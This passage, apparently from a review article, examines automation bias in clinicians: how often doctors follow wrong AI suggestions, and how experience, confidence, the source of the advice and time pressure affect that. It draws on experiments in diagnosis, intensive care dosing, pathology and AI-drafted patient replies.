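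In the second row, showing a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, and showing a wrong one raised it by about 16. If the doctors had relied on the suggestions appropriately, the first increase would have been large and the second close to zero. On these small numbers, the doctors seem to have moved towards the suggestion by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

The doctors still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. They included a correct diagnosis among their top three in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favoured the assistant, because doctors working without it were not allowed to look anything up. One author works for the company that makes the assistant. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so in an ordinary clinic the assistant would probably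 make fewer wrong suggestions and doctors would have less room to improve.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all of these experiments, clinicians made decisions without learning what happened to the patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether seeing patients' outcomes would teach clinicians to stop following wrong AI advice. It reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors.

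Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

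| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "high sensitivity" | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "low sensitivity" | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "high sensitivity" | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "low sensitivity" | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors withheld a working drug from many patients because of a false label. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the patients with a favourable label and came to believe that it worked.

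The number of patients treated in each group may explain how this happens. In the second experiment, a doctor who treated patients at the average rates gave the drug to about 23 patients labelled as highly sensitive, of whom about 16 recovered, and to only 11 of the other group, of whom about 8 recovered. If she judged by how often treatment and recovery occurred together, the label looked accurate and the drug looked effective. She could find out otherwise only by looking at the roughly 25 patients she had not treated, about 18 of whom recovered. The label therefore influenced whom she treated, and so the evidence she had for judging the label. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it more highly, although a correlation cannot prove the mechanism.

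In one row of the table, the doctors' rating was almost exactly right. When the drug worked, they rated it at 51 for patients with supposedly low sensitivity, and the true value was 50. This was also the group in which they came closest to treating half the patients and leaving half untreated, which is the best way to learn what a drug does. The accurate rating may be a coincidence, but it fits the explanation.

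Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying these results to real practice. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no knowledge of their own to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Relying on a classification is often sensible in that position, and medical training encourages it. This justifies the early decisions better than the final ratings, which each doctor gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Every participant also saw labels from an AI, so the study can't show whether the effect is specific to AI. It may apply to labels in general, since an earlier version of the study, with members of the public and labels not described as AI-based, produced the same pattern.

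Outside the laboratory, doctors get much less feedback than this. If 60 immediate and unambiguous outcomes did not correct a false label, occasional news of a patient's progress is unlikely to do so.

### Experience

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but how much it helps depends on the kind of experience. In the mammogram experiment, the accuracy of the least and most experienced radiologists differed by less than 3 percentage points when the suggestions were right, but by almost 26 when they were wrong. Because good advice nearly hid the difference in skill, a hospital that judged its staff only by their results with a well-functioning tool could conclude that its junior readers were as good as its senior ones, and would discover the mistake only when the tool failed.

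*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, also reports that junior trainees and people outside their specialty agree with incorrect AI output more often. Goddard and colleagues list experience with the specific task among the factors that affect automation bias. Vinas's participants had worked for 13 and 11 years on average, but none of that experience concerned the invented disease, which helps explain why they showed the same pattern as members of the public.

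The protection therefore probably does not extend to subjects a clinician doesn't know well. A surgeon with 20 years' practice who asks a chatbot a non-surgical question, as surgeons often do on OpenEvidence, may be about as likely as a trainee to follow wrong advice.

Keeping such tools away from inexperienced staff could have a drawback, because the least skilled may also have the most to gain. In the Spanish study, the quarter of doctors who did worst unaided improved by about 35 points with the assistant, while the best quarter showed no clear change. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat this as a hypothesis, because they ranked the doctors by their unaided results in the same study. A doctor who had bad luck in those cases would seem to improve afterwards even if the assistant did nothing.

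The benefit of experience also depends on when a clinician sees the AI's advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, whereas laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their thinking. That advantage shrank when physicians saw the AI's recommendation before reaching a judgment. They deferred to it more, and explanations from an LLM had a particularly strong effect when they came first. A senior doctor who starts from a generated draft may therefore get less protection from her experience than one who reads the draft after making up her mind.

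### Confidence

In the study of general practitioners and skin lesions, the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points after incorrect information, while their correct diagnoses fell by 24 points. Correct information on everyday cases raised confidence by 12.7 points, so confidence did depend to some extent on the quality of the information.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a similar finding by Ong and colleagues. Clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work less demanding with the AI, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. A clinician who double-checks only when she feels unsure will therefore miss many of these negative consultations, because the wrong advice also makes her more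 confident.

Clinicians' satisfaction with a tool is also a poor guide to how often it is wrong. The Spanish doctors rated their assistant 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, although its top suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which they saw it.

It is less clear whether general trust in AI makes people follow wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues name trust and confidence as factors that influence automation bias. Vinas and colleagues expected doctors with a favourable attitude to AI to rely more on the false labels, but in their first experiment neither attitudes nor the perceived reliability of the AI predicted how the doctors treated patients. They measured both with questionnaires after the task, and people's answers may not reflect how they behave with AI. On this evidence, a hospital could not identify the staff most likely to follow wrong advice by asking about their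 attitudes to AI.

### How hard the advice is to check

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to corroborate independently. Sánchez offers a related explanation for why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can easily inspect the one spot that an AI marks on a mammogram, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis herself. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since the trials he reviews did not test it. The mammogram experiment also shows that advice on images can still mislead clinicians. A suggested BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the whole image, so checking it means rating the mammogram again.

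*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous cases and with rare conditions. In both, the clinician has less to check the advice against. The findings in an ambiguous case fit several diagnoses, including the wrong one the AI suggested. With a rare condition, she may never have seen another patient who had it and could be compared with this one.

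In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues found that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected automation bias. This may be partly because a more complex task doesn't necessarily make the output harder to check. Prescribing for a patient who takes ten medicines is more complicated than for one who takes two, but a doctor can look up a single interaction in a drug reference just as quickly.

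Doctors may also do worse with an AI assistant on easy cases. When Cusacovich and colleagues divided their cases by difficulty, doctors did about 44 points better with the assistant in the hardest quarter and about 8 points worse in the easiest. Both figures need caution because the researchers measured difficulty by how doctors did without the assistant, which exaggerates differences of this kind. There is still reason to expect some harm in easy cases, because a doctor who would have reached the right diagnosis alone has no error for the assistant to correct, but a wrong suggestion could change her mind.

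## When do clinicians reject wrong advice, and is a machine's error more persuasive than a colleague's?

Clinicians follow wrong advice from people as well as from machines, and experiments that compare the two directly have found little difference. In the trial from Pakistan, physicians scored 14 points lower when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that this drop resembles the known effect of any wrong information, including a colleague's, and argue that uniform suspicion of AI is the wrong remedy.

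The trial cannot test this objection because it had neither a group without advice nor one that received the same errors from a colleague. Other experiments provide parts of both comparisons.

### The same advice from an "AI" and a "radiologist"

Researchers can isolate the effect of the source by changing only the label on the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from a chest X-ray, a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

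Radiologists performed 40% better with right suggestions than with wrong ones, and the other physicians 38% better. Whether the label named an AI as the source made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. Laypeople's and clinicians' opinions of AI advice may therefore be a poor guide to how they would act on it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, for example, participants rated medical advice as less reliable when its label named an AI, but those ratings alone don't show whether they would follow it less often.

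The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a moderate effect of the label, though the experiment makes a very large one unlikely. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, and the published estimates and standard errors are compatible both with no difference and with one label roughly doubling the odds of a correct diagnosis. A physician who is right half the time would then be right two-thirds of the time.

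A later experiment hints at a small advantage for advice labelled as AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice. Overall, physicians were more accurate when the advice carried an AI label. The difference was 3% among radiologists and 4% among the others, and neither was significant on its own. Radiologists no longer rated the AI's advice as poorer, and they felt more confident when they received it. An AI label might also make physicians follow wrong advice more often, but this experiment did not test that.

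The Pakistani trial had no group without advice, but an experiment outside medicine did. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 university students screened résumés. They scored 68.2% without advice, 72.7% with correct advice and 57.6% with wrong advice, so wrong advice lowered their scores by about 11 points compared with working alone. Averaged over correct and wrong advice, students scored 70.4% when the advice supposedly came from a human and 67.4% when it supposedly came from an AI. In a second experiment, the AI group scored slightly higher. Students are not clinicians, but these results fit the view that wrong advice does harm whether it seems to come from a person or an AI.

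Experiments with labels test what people believe about an adviser, using advice that humans wrote. An LLM may also persuade people because it can produce a long, confident argument for a wrong answer, which these experiments don't test. Sánchez considers it plausible that such language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies he identified tested this directly.

Timing may also make a machine's error more harmful. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and can then discuss it. Software often displays its answer straight away, when physicians are more inclined to defer to it.

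### When the wrong suggestion comes from a colleague

Older research suggests that clinicians accept wrong suggestions even without AI. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) asked 38 Dutch internal medicine residents to judge eight suggested diagnoses, of the kind a family doctor or ambulance crew might pass on with a patient. The residents had 75 seconds per case and accepted 80% of the right suggestions. The paper reports that they also accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but its average scores imply about 41%.

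Even the lower figure is probably too high to blame on difficult cases. In a pilot study, 15 similar participants diagnosed the same cases without suggestions. They correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that later came with a wrong suggestion. The comparison is rough because the pilot participants wrote down a diagnosis, whereas the residents only agreed or disagreed with one.

A colleague's error does not always mislead clinicians, however. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), an experiment Zwaan co-authored, medical interns diagnosed six patients from referral letters that suggested the right diagnosis, a wrong one or none. The 39 interns in the main analysis averaged 0.51 out of 1 with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 with no suggestion, a difference that chance could easily explain.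 But they considered fewer alternative diagnoses after a wrong suggestion, an average of 1.42 compared with 1.85. This could matter if the patient's condition changes and the first diagnosis no longer fits.

Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors may reason more deliberately and so notice when a suggestion conflicts with the findings. That is possible, but the sample was small and the results varied widely between cases, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. These studies support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's main point. Good evidence shows that wrong advice misleads clinicians, though there is none that it misleads them more because a machine gave it. But the interns' results show that "any wrong information" is too broad.

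### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Physicians can be much better at rejecting wrong advice than most of the experiments so far suggest. In the preprint *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) studied 38 intensive care physicians treating simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians could examine a mannequin, read its chart and watch a monitor of its vital signs. They then chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. After they had chosen, a screen showed the doses that an AI supposedly recommended.

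The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each physician saw four that were safe and two that were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians could revise their own doses and ask for a more senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were already senior. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the AI's recommendation.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes the cases in which they asked for another opinion, which would probably have led to a rejection. They did neither for about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Junior physicians asked for another opinion 65% of the time, compared with 25% for senior physicians.

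In one unsafe scenario per physician, the study also had a researcher playing the bedside nurse try up to three times to change the physician's decision about the AI's recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation and then let it go ahead. The physicians had already announced a decision when the nurse spoke, so this result does not mean that a nurse is less persuasive than an AI.

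Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or significantly more at the patient's data. They probably recognised the error from the dose itself, without checking further. An extreme dose stands out to a physician who has just chosen her own, but a moderately wrong one might not.

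This limits what we can learn about hallucinations from the result. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, a conference abstract about the same simulation, calls the unsafe recommendations "potentially hallucinatory". But they were extreme doses on a screen. A hallucinated line in a clinical note can be plausible for the patient.

### The PreA trial

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of copying in real clinics. Their chatbot, PreA, interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a referral report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, and their consultations were 28.7% shorter when the patient had used PreA alone.

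If specialists had copied the reports, their notes on patients who used PreA should have differed from their notes on other patients. The researchers tested whether a classifier, software that sorts items into groups, could tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the two sets in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

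Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weak evidence that specialists would reject an error, because the trial did not include deliberately wrong reports. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases, and most of the remaining notes had no diagnosis to compare. Copying can't be detected when the chatbot suggests what the specialist would have written anyway. A few copied errors would also be hard to detect with a method that looks for systematic differences across hundreds of notes.

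Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA's reports useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 particularly valued the preliminary diagnoses. They may have weighed these diagnoses carefully against what the patient told them, but the notes cannot show whether they did.

### Why clinicians resist in some studies and not in others

The errors in intensive care were blatant, whereas the researchers in Pakistan designed theirs to be subtle. The 2021 X-ray experiment shows how much this difference can matter. Wrong advice had a particularly large effect in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. Physicians who haven't noticed an abnormality have no finding of their own to contradict the wrong advice.

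The intensive care physicians had also formed their own view of the patient before they saw the AI's, whereas participants in the X-ray experiment saw the advice with the image. But the general practitioners who assessed skin lesions had formed a view first too, and wrong information still made them less accurate. The difference may be that the intensive care physicians were working in their own specialty and had firmer grounds for trusting their first judgment.

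Intensive care physicians could stop the AI and still be influenced by it. They changed their own doses in 46% of the scenarios after seeing the AI's. Their vasopressor dose changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the larger change does not mean that physicians gave them more weight. In one scenario where the unsafe advice clearly influenced physicians, the effect seemed to disappear among those who had not asked for another opinion. The physicians it affected may therefore have been unsure, and a colleague might have corrected them.

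It is harder to judge how much the stakes matter. A physician standing beside a mannequin may take more care than one who clicks through X-rays online, and the question about stopping an automatic infusion drew attention to the danger. Real stakes can also make it harder to reject advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, although an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, she has to reassure the patient and document why she is not ordering a biopsy, and the patient could suffer if the tool is right. Accepting the flag may be easier, even though her own judgment is well founded.

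These explanations are plausible but untested, because the studies differed in many ways at once. Individual clinicians also respond differently to wrong advice. In the X-ray experiment, 28% of the radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, but another 28% misdiagnosed both cases. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% misdiagnosed both. Each person received only two wrong suggestions, so some of this variation must be chance. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

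### Rejecting advice that is right

A clinician can avoid every commission error by rejecting all of an AI's advice, but she then loses its benefits. The intensive care physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Not all of these decisions were mistakes, because doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. Still, when most advice is safe, suspicion could lead clinicians to reject many useful recommendations.

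Suppose a similar tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe. If physicians stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones, they will stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Physicians would probably become less suspicious of a tool that was so rarely wrong. They would then stop fewer safe recommendations, but they might miss more unsafe ones.

Under-reliance also appears in trials of chatbots. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use an LLM and 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians could have scored much higher on these cases by using more of what the model could produce.

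Physicians who score poorly with an LLM may never have seen its best answers. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) observed 12 clinicians working on complex cases. The clinicians mostly used simple prompts to look things up or confirm an idea, and they often scanned the answer for one confirming detail before moving on. A low score with an LLM can therefore mean that a physician rejected good advice, overlooked it or never asked for it.

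### Better on average, worse for some patients

Other trials have found a clear benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and those with access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Rahdari and colleagues note that the GPT-4 group also spent more time on each case. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* points out, however, that this group did not outperform GPT-4 alone. The Spanish doctors in the simulated consultations also did better overall with their assistant, despite its many wrong suggestions.

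*human ai dyads need new evaluation models* summarises an article in which Rodman and Zwaan propose asking whether a clinician and an AI together perform better than human reasoning alone. That is a sensible test of whether a tool is worth using, but an improved average can hide new errors. Suppose a clinician makes 70 correct decisions in 100 cases without a tool. The tool leads her to correct 10 wrong decisions but also to change 4 right ones to wrong, so she now makes 76 correct decisions. If every wrong decision harms a patient, the tool protects 10 patients and harms 4 who would otherwise have been fine.

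The same example shows why uniform suspicion is a poor remedy:

| How she uses the tool | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions made wrong | Correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works without it | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| She uses it as described | 10 | 4 | 76 |
| She becomes half as likely to follow any of its advice | 5 | 2 | 73 |
| She becomes half as likely to follow only its wrong advice | 10 | 2 | 78 |

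A clinician who becomes more suspicious of all the tool's advice spares two patients an error but leaves five others with errors that the tool would have corrected. She does best if she becomes more suspicious only when the advice is wrong, but for that she needs some way to recognise wrong advice. General suspicion could still be better overall if the two errors are much more serious than the five.

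Whether a tool helps also depends on how good the clinician is without it. In the example, the clinician corrects a third of her wrong decisions and spoils about 6% of her right ones. At the same rates, a colleague who makes 90 correct decisions in 100 without the tool would correct about 3 of her 10 wrong decisions and spoil about 5 of her 90 right ones, so the tool would make her slightly worse. The tool stops helping at about 85 correct decisions in 100. That threshold would be higher if better clinicians also resist wrong advice more often, as the mammogram experiment suggests they do.

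In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from LLMs significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the models' answers were biased.

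## Does time pressure make clinicians accept more wrong output?

To reject only the wrong advice, clinicians have to check the AI's output, which takes time. Busy clinicians therefore seem likely to accept more errors, and many publications state this as fact. AHRQ says that people over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure or high workload. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time constraints among the conditions that make automation bias more likely.

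Experiments partly support the idea that time pressure makes clinicians accept more wrong output. People under time pressure tend to give AI advice more weight when they see it before working out their own answer. But in the most direct experiment with clinicians, a time limit did not make them abandon more correct judgments.

### What a check costs

A check is worth its time when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm from missing it > cost of the check

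Both sides need the same unit, so the harm here is in minutes of a clinician's time. Imagine a doctor who spends 3 minutes checking each AI-drafted reply to a patient. If 2% of the drafts contain a serious error and her check finds 80% of them, the check pays when the harm from a missed error is worth more than

3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 188 minutes

A wrong dose that puts a patient in hospital easily exceeds that figure, though a clumsy sentence does not come near it. Checking 40 drafts a day still takes the doctor two hours, and it catches about two errors every three days.

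A minute is worth more on a busy day because other patients are waiting. If the workload triples the value of a minute, the threshold for checking also triples, from about 188 minutes of harm to about 563. Errors with a harm between those two figures are worth checking for on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A doctor who checks less when she is busy may therefore be using her time sensibly, and an observer who saw only the missed errors could mistake this for automation bias.

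The clinician can also shorten the check. Suppose a one-minute skim finds half of the errors. The skim is worth doing if an error would cause more than 100 minutes of harm. The other two minutes of the full check find only another 30% of the errors, so they are worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 333 minutes. When time runs short, it therefore makes sense to drop the thorough part first. But that part finds invented scans and missing symptoms, which a skim is likely to miss because it mostly catches errors that look odd on the page.

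In practice, the doctor has to guess most of these numbers. If a run of good drafts has convinced her that only 0.5% contain a serious error, she will skip the 3-minute check unless the harm from an error exceeds 750 minutes. She may also check less than the patient would want, because the check takes her time while the patient bears most of the harm. Haste can also make the check less effective. If she finds only 40% of the errors when she rushes, a 3-minute check is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds 375 minutes.

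Time pressure may also affect clinicians who intend to check the AI's output. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) explains this through anchoring. People start from the answer they are shown and adjust it towards their own, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. Their final answer then stays closer to the AI's, even though they never decided to trust it more.

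### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested how a time limit affected 28 pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They later extended the analysis in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology team. Fifteen of them had more than 15 years' experience.

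The participants looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because many genetic tests work reliably only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may run a test on an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

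Each expert made estimates for all 20 images without the AI and then, two weeks later, made them again with the AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The researchers used real output from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
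|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.55 points | 15.29 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 points | 12.23 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the negative consultations | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |
| Average reliance on the AI's figure, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The time limit added 1.7 percentage points to the average error when the experts worked alone, and 0.5 points when they had the AI. With the AI, they were more accurate in ten seconds than they had been alone without a limit. The AI therefore seems to have offset some of the harm from haste, but the difference between the two increases was far from statistically significant (p = 0.46), and the 1.7-point increase was only just significant on a one-sided test. The experts also always did the AI round second, so practice may explain some of their improvement.

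About 7% of the judgments with AI were negative consultations, both with and without the time limit. There were too few judgments to rule out an effect. By a rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent, the results are compatible with a true difference of about 4 percentage points in either direction, more than half of the 7% rate.

The AI also helped the experts' decisions less than the improvement in their average error suggests. In 67 cases, an expert switched from her own side of the 25% line to the AI's. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these cases and introduced one in the other 38. The average error could still fall because most changes to an estimate do not cross the line. For example, if the true figure is 70%, moving from 50% to 65% makes the estimate much more accurate but does not change the decision about the test.

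Negative consultations were about 8 points further from the truth under the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe but did not make it more frequent. They did not test the 8-point difference for statistical significance because they had so few cases. Errors varied widely in size within each group of 19, so chance could easily produce a difference that large.

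### How much more the experts relied on the AI

The clearest effect of the limit was the rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, the result is 20 ÷ (20 + 20), or 0.5, the same as her weight of advice. The variant always stays between 0 and 1, whereas the weight of advice exceeds 1 if someone moves past the AI's figure.

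However, this variant ignores the direction of the change. If the expert moves from 20% down to 10%, away from the AI's 60%, her weight of advice is −0.25, but her reliance is 10 ÷ (50 + 10), or about 0.17. Any change between the two rounds therefore counts as reliance, even if the AI didn't cause it. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, so some of the rise in reliance may be noise. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for direction. In that model, the weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the time limit, and the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Noisy first estimates could affect this result too, but it makes a real increase in reliance more likely.

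The time limit increased reliance only slightly. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would end at about 39% without the limit and about 42% with it. A difference this small changes the decision only when the estimate is already close to 25%. If the AI's estimate were 30%, the same expert would end at 24.8% without the limit and 25.4% with it. This may be why reliance rose while the number of negative consultations stayed the same. Experience had an effect of similar size, with reliance falling by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale, such as from 5–10 years of practice to 10–15 years.

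It is also unclear whether relying more on the AI was a mistake. The experts' own estimates were somewhat worse under the time limit, which gave them a reason to rely on the AI more. The extra reliance does harm when the AI is wrong, and the experts could only partly tell when it was. They gave poor advice less weight than good advice, but still moved towards it.

### Why experiments outside medicine disagree

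Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting results from research on automation in general. Rice and colleagues found that people depended on automation more under time pressure, but Rieger and Manzey found that they relied on it less. Results on anchoring are also mixed. Time limits increased the influence of an AI's prediction when people forecast students' performance, but had no significant effect on the influence of an anchor when consumers judged prices.

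Swaroop and colleagues ran two experiments that help explain the disagreement. Members of the public played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens, using a set of logical rules for each patient. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an effective but inferior one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the case. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

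In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without timers or with timers prompting them to finish each patient within a minute. The researchers counted how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or not the best.

| When participants saw the recommendation | Same answer as a poor recommendation, no timer | Same answer, with timers | Time per patient, no timer | Time per patient, with timers |
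|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| After giving their own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, time pressure raised agreement with poor recommendations by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). This increase probably overstates the AI's influence, because hurried people make more mistakes of their own and some of these will match the AI's. Also, half of the poor recommendations were medicines that worked, so a participant could quickly confirm that the medicine was acceptable without looking for a better one.

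As with the pathologists, AI limited the drop in average accuracy under time pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51 among participants without AI, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 among those who saw the recommendation with the puzzle. They followed more bad advice, but the good advice prevented many errors they would have made in a hurry.

In the first experiment, with 159 people, agreement with poor recommendations rose much less, from 51% to 56%, and chance could explain the rise (p = 0.13). Each participant alternated between periods with and without a timer, and Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was gone. Comparing the same people with and without time pressure may therefore underestimate its effect. The pathologists also worked under both conditions, so their results may also have understated the effect.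 Clinicians who learn to review quickly on busy days may keep the habit on quiet ones, but a 20-minute experiment with puzzles is too limited to show whether they do.

Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, found that people did not consistently rely more on the AI when they had less time to study a case before giving a first answer. They usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing its recommendation.

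People under time pressure may choose whichever answer takes the least work, which would explain much of the disagreement among these findings. Accepting the AI's answer is easiest when it is on the screen from the start, but once people have given their own answer, keeping that is easier. No single experiment here tested this explanation across all the arrangements.

It also suggests that time pressure affects different clinical tools differently. A scribe's note or a drafted reply is complete before the clinician writes anything, and she can accept it with a click, so haste should lead to more commission errors. A prescribing alert usually appears after she has chosen a drug, so haste should make her more likely to dismiss it, even when it is right.

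Time pressure can also make people search less for evidence without changing how much they trust the advice. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) found that people doing a simulated medical search task searched less when they were short of time and when they had an automated aid. People who worked with the aid still did worse than the aid alone. A radiologist who searched less would mainly make more omission errors, because she would look at less of the area the AI had left unmarked.

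### Reviewing drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians correct AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages. According to the PCMed Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 18 patient messages with AI drafts to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the physicians had removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

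The 20 physicians each received four flawed drafts and missed the error in about two-thirds of them, so roughly 53 of the 80 replies would have reached patients with the error. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, also reports that most of the physicians missed significant errors.

This is strong evidence that physicians often miss errors when they review drafts, but it does not show that haste was the cause, because the study did not compare physicians who had more time with physicians who had less. The study also cannot predict the rate in ordinary practice. More than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, which should have made participants more likely to expect errors, but a physician who knows the patient may notice errors that a participant in a simulation would miss.

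The result lowers the value of a check. A 3-minute check that finds only a third of the errors is worthwhile when the harm exceeds 450 minutes, compared with 188 minutes for one that finds 80%. Poor detection thus weakens the case for checking almost as much as a workload that triples the value of a minute. Extra time also helps less, since a physician who reads a plausible draft for longer may still miss its errors.

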